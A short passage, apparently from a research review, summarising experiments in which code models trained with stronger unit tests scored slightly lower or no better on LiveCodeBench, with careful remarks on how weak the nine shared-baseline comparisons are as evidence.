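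Chambon and colleagues found a gain on their own problems, whose scoring includes the new kind of test, but a loss on LiveCodeBench. They trained each of three models on three versions of the stronger tests, and all nine results were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench than those of the same model trained on the original tests. Each difference is small compared with the uncertainty from a few hundred test problems. The nine comparisons also share three baselines and one set of problems, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent results.

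Zhang's preregistered comparison found almost no difference between models trained on weak and strong tests. In all these experiments, stronger tests made selection much more precise but changed trained models' single-attempt scores by only a few points, and not always for the better.
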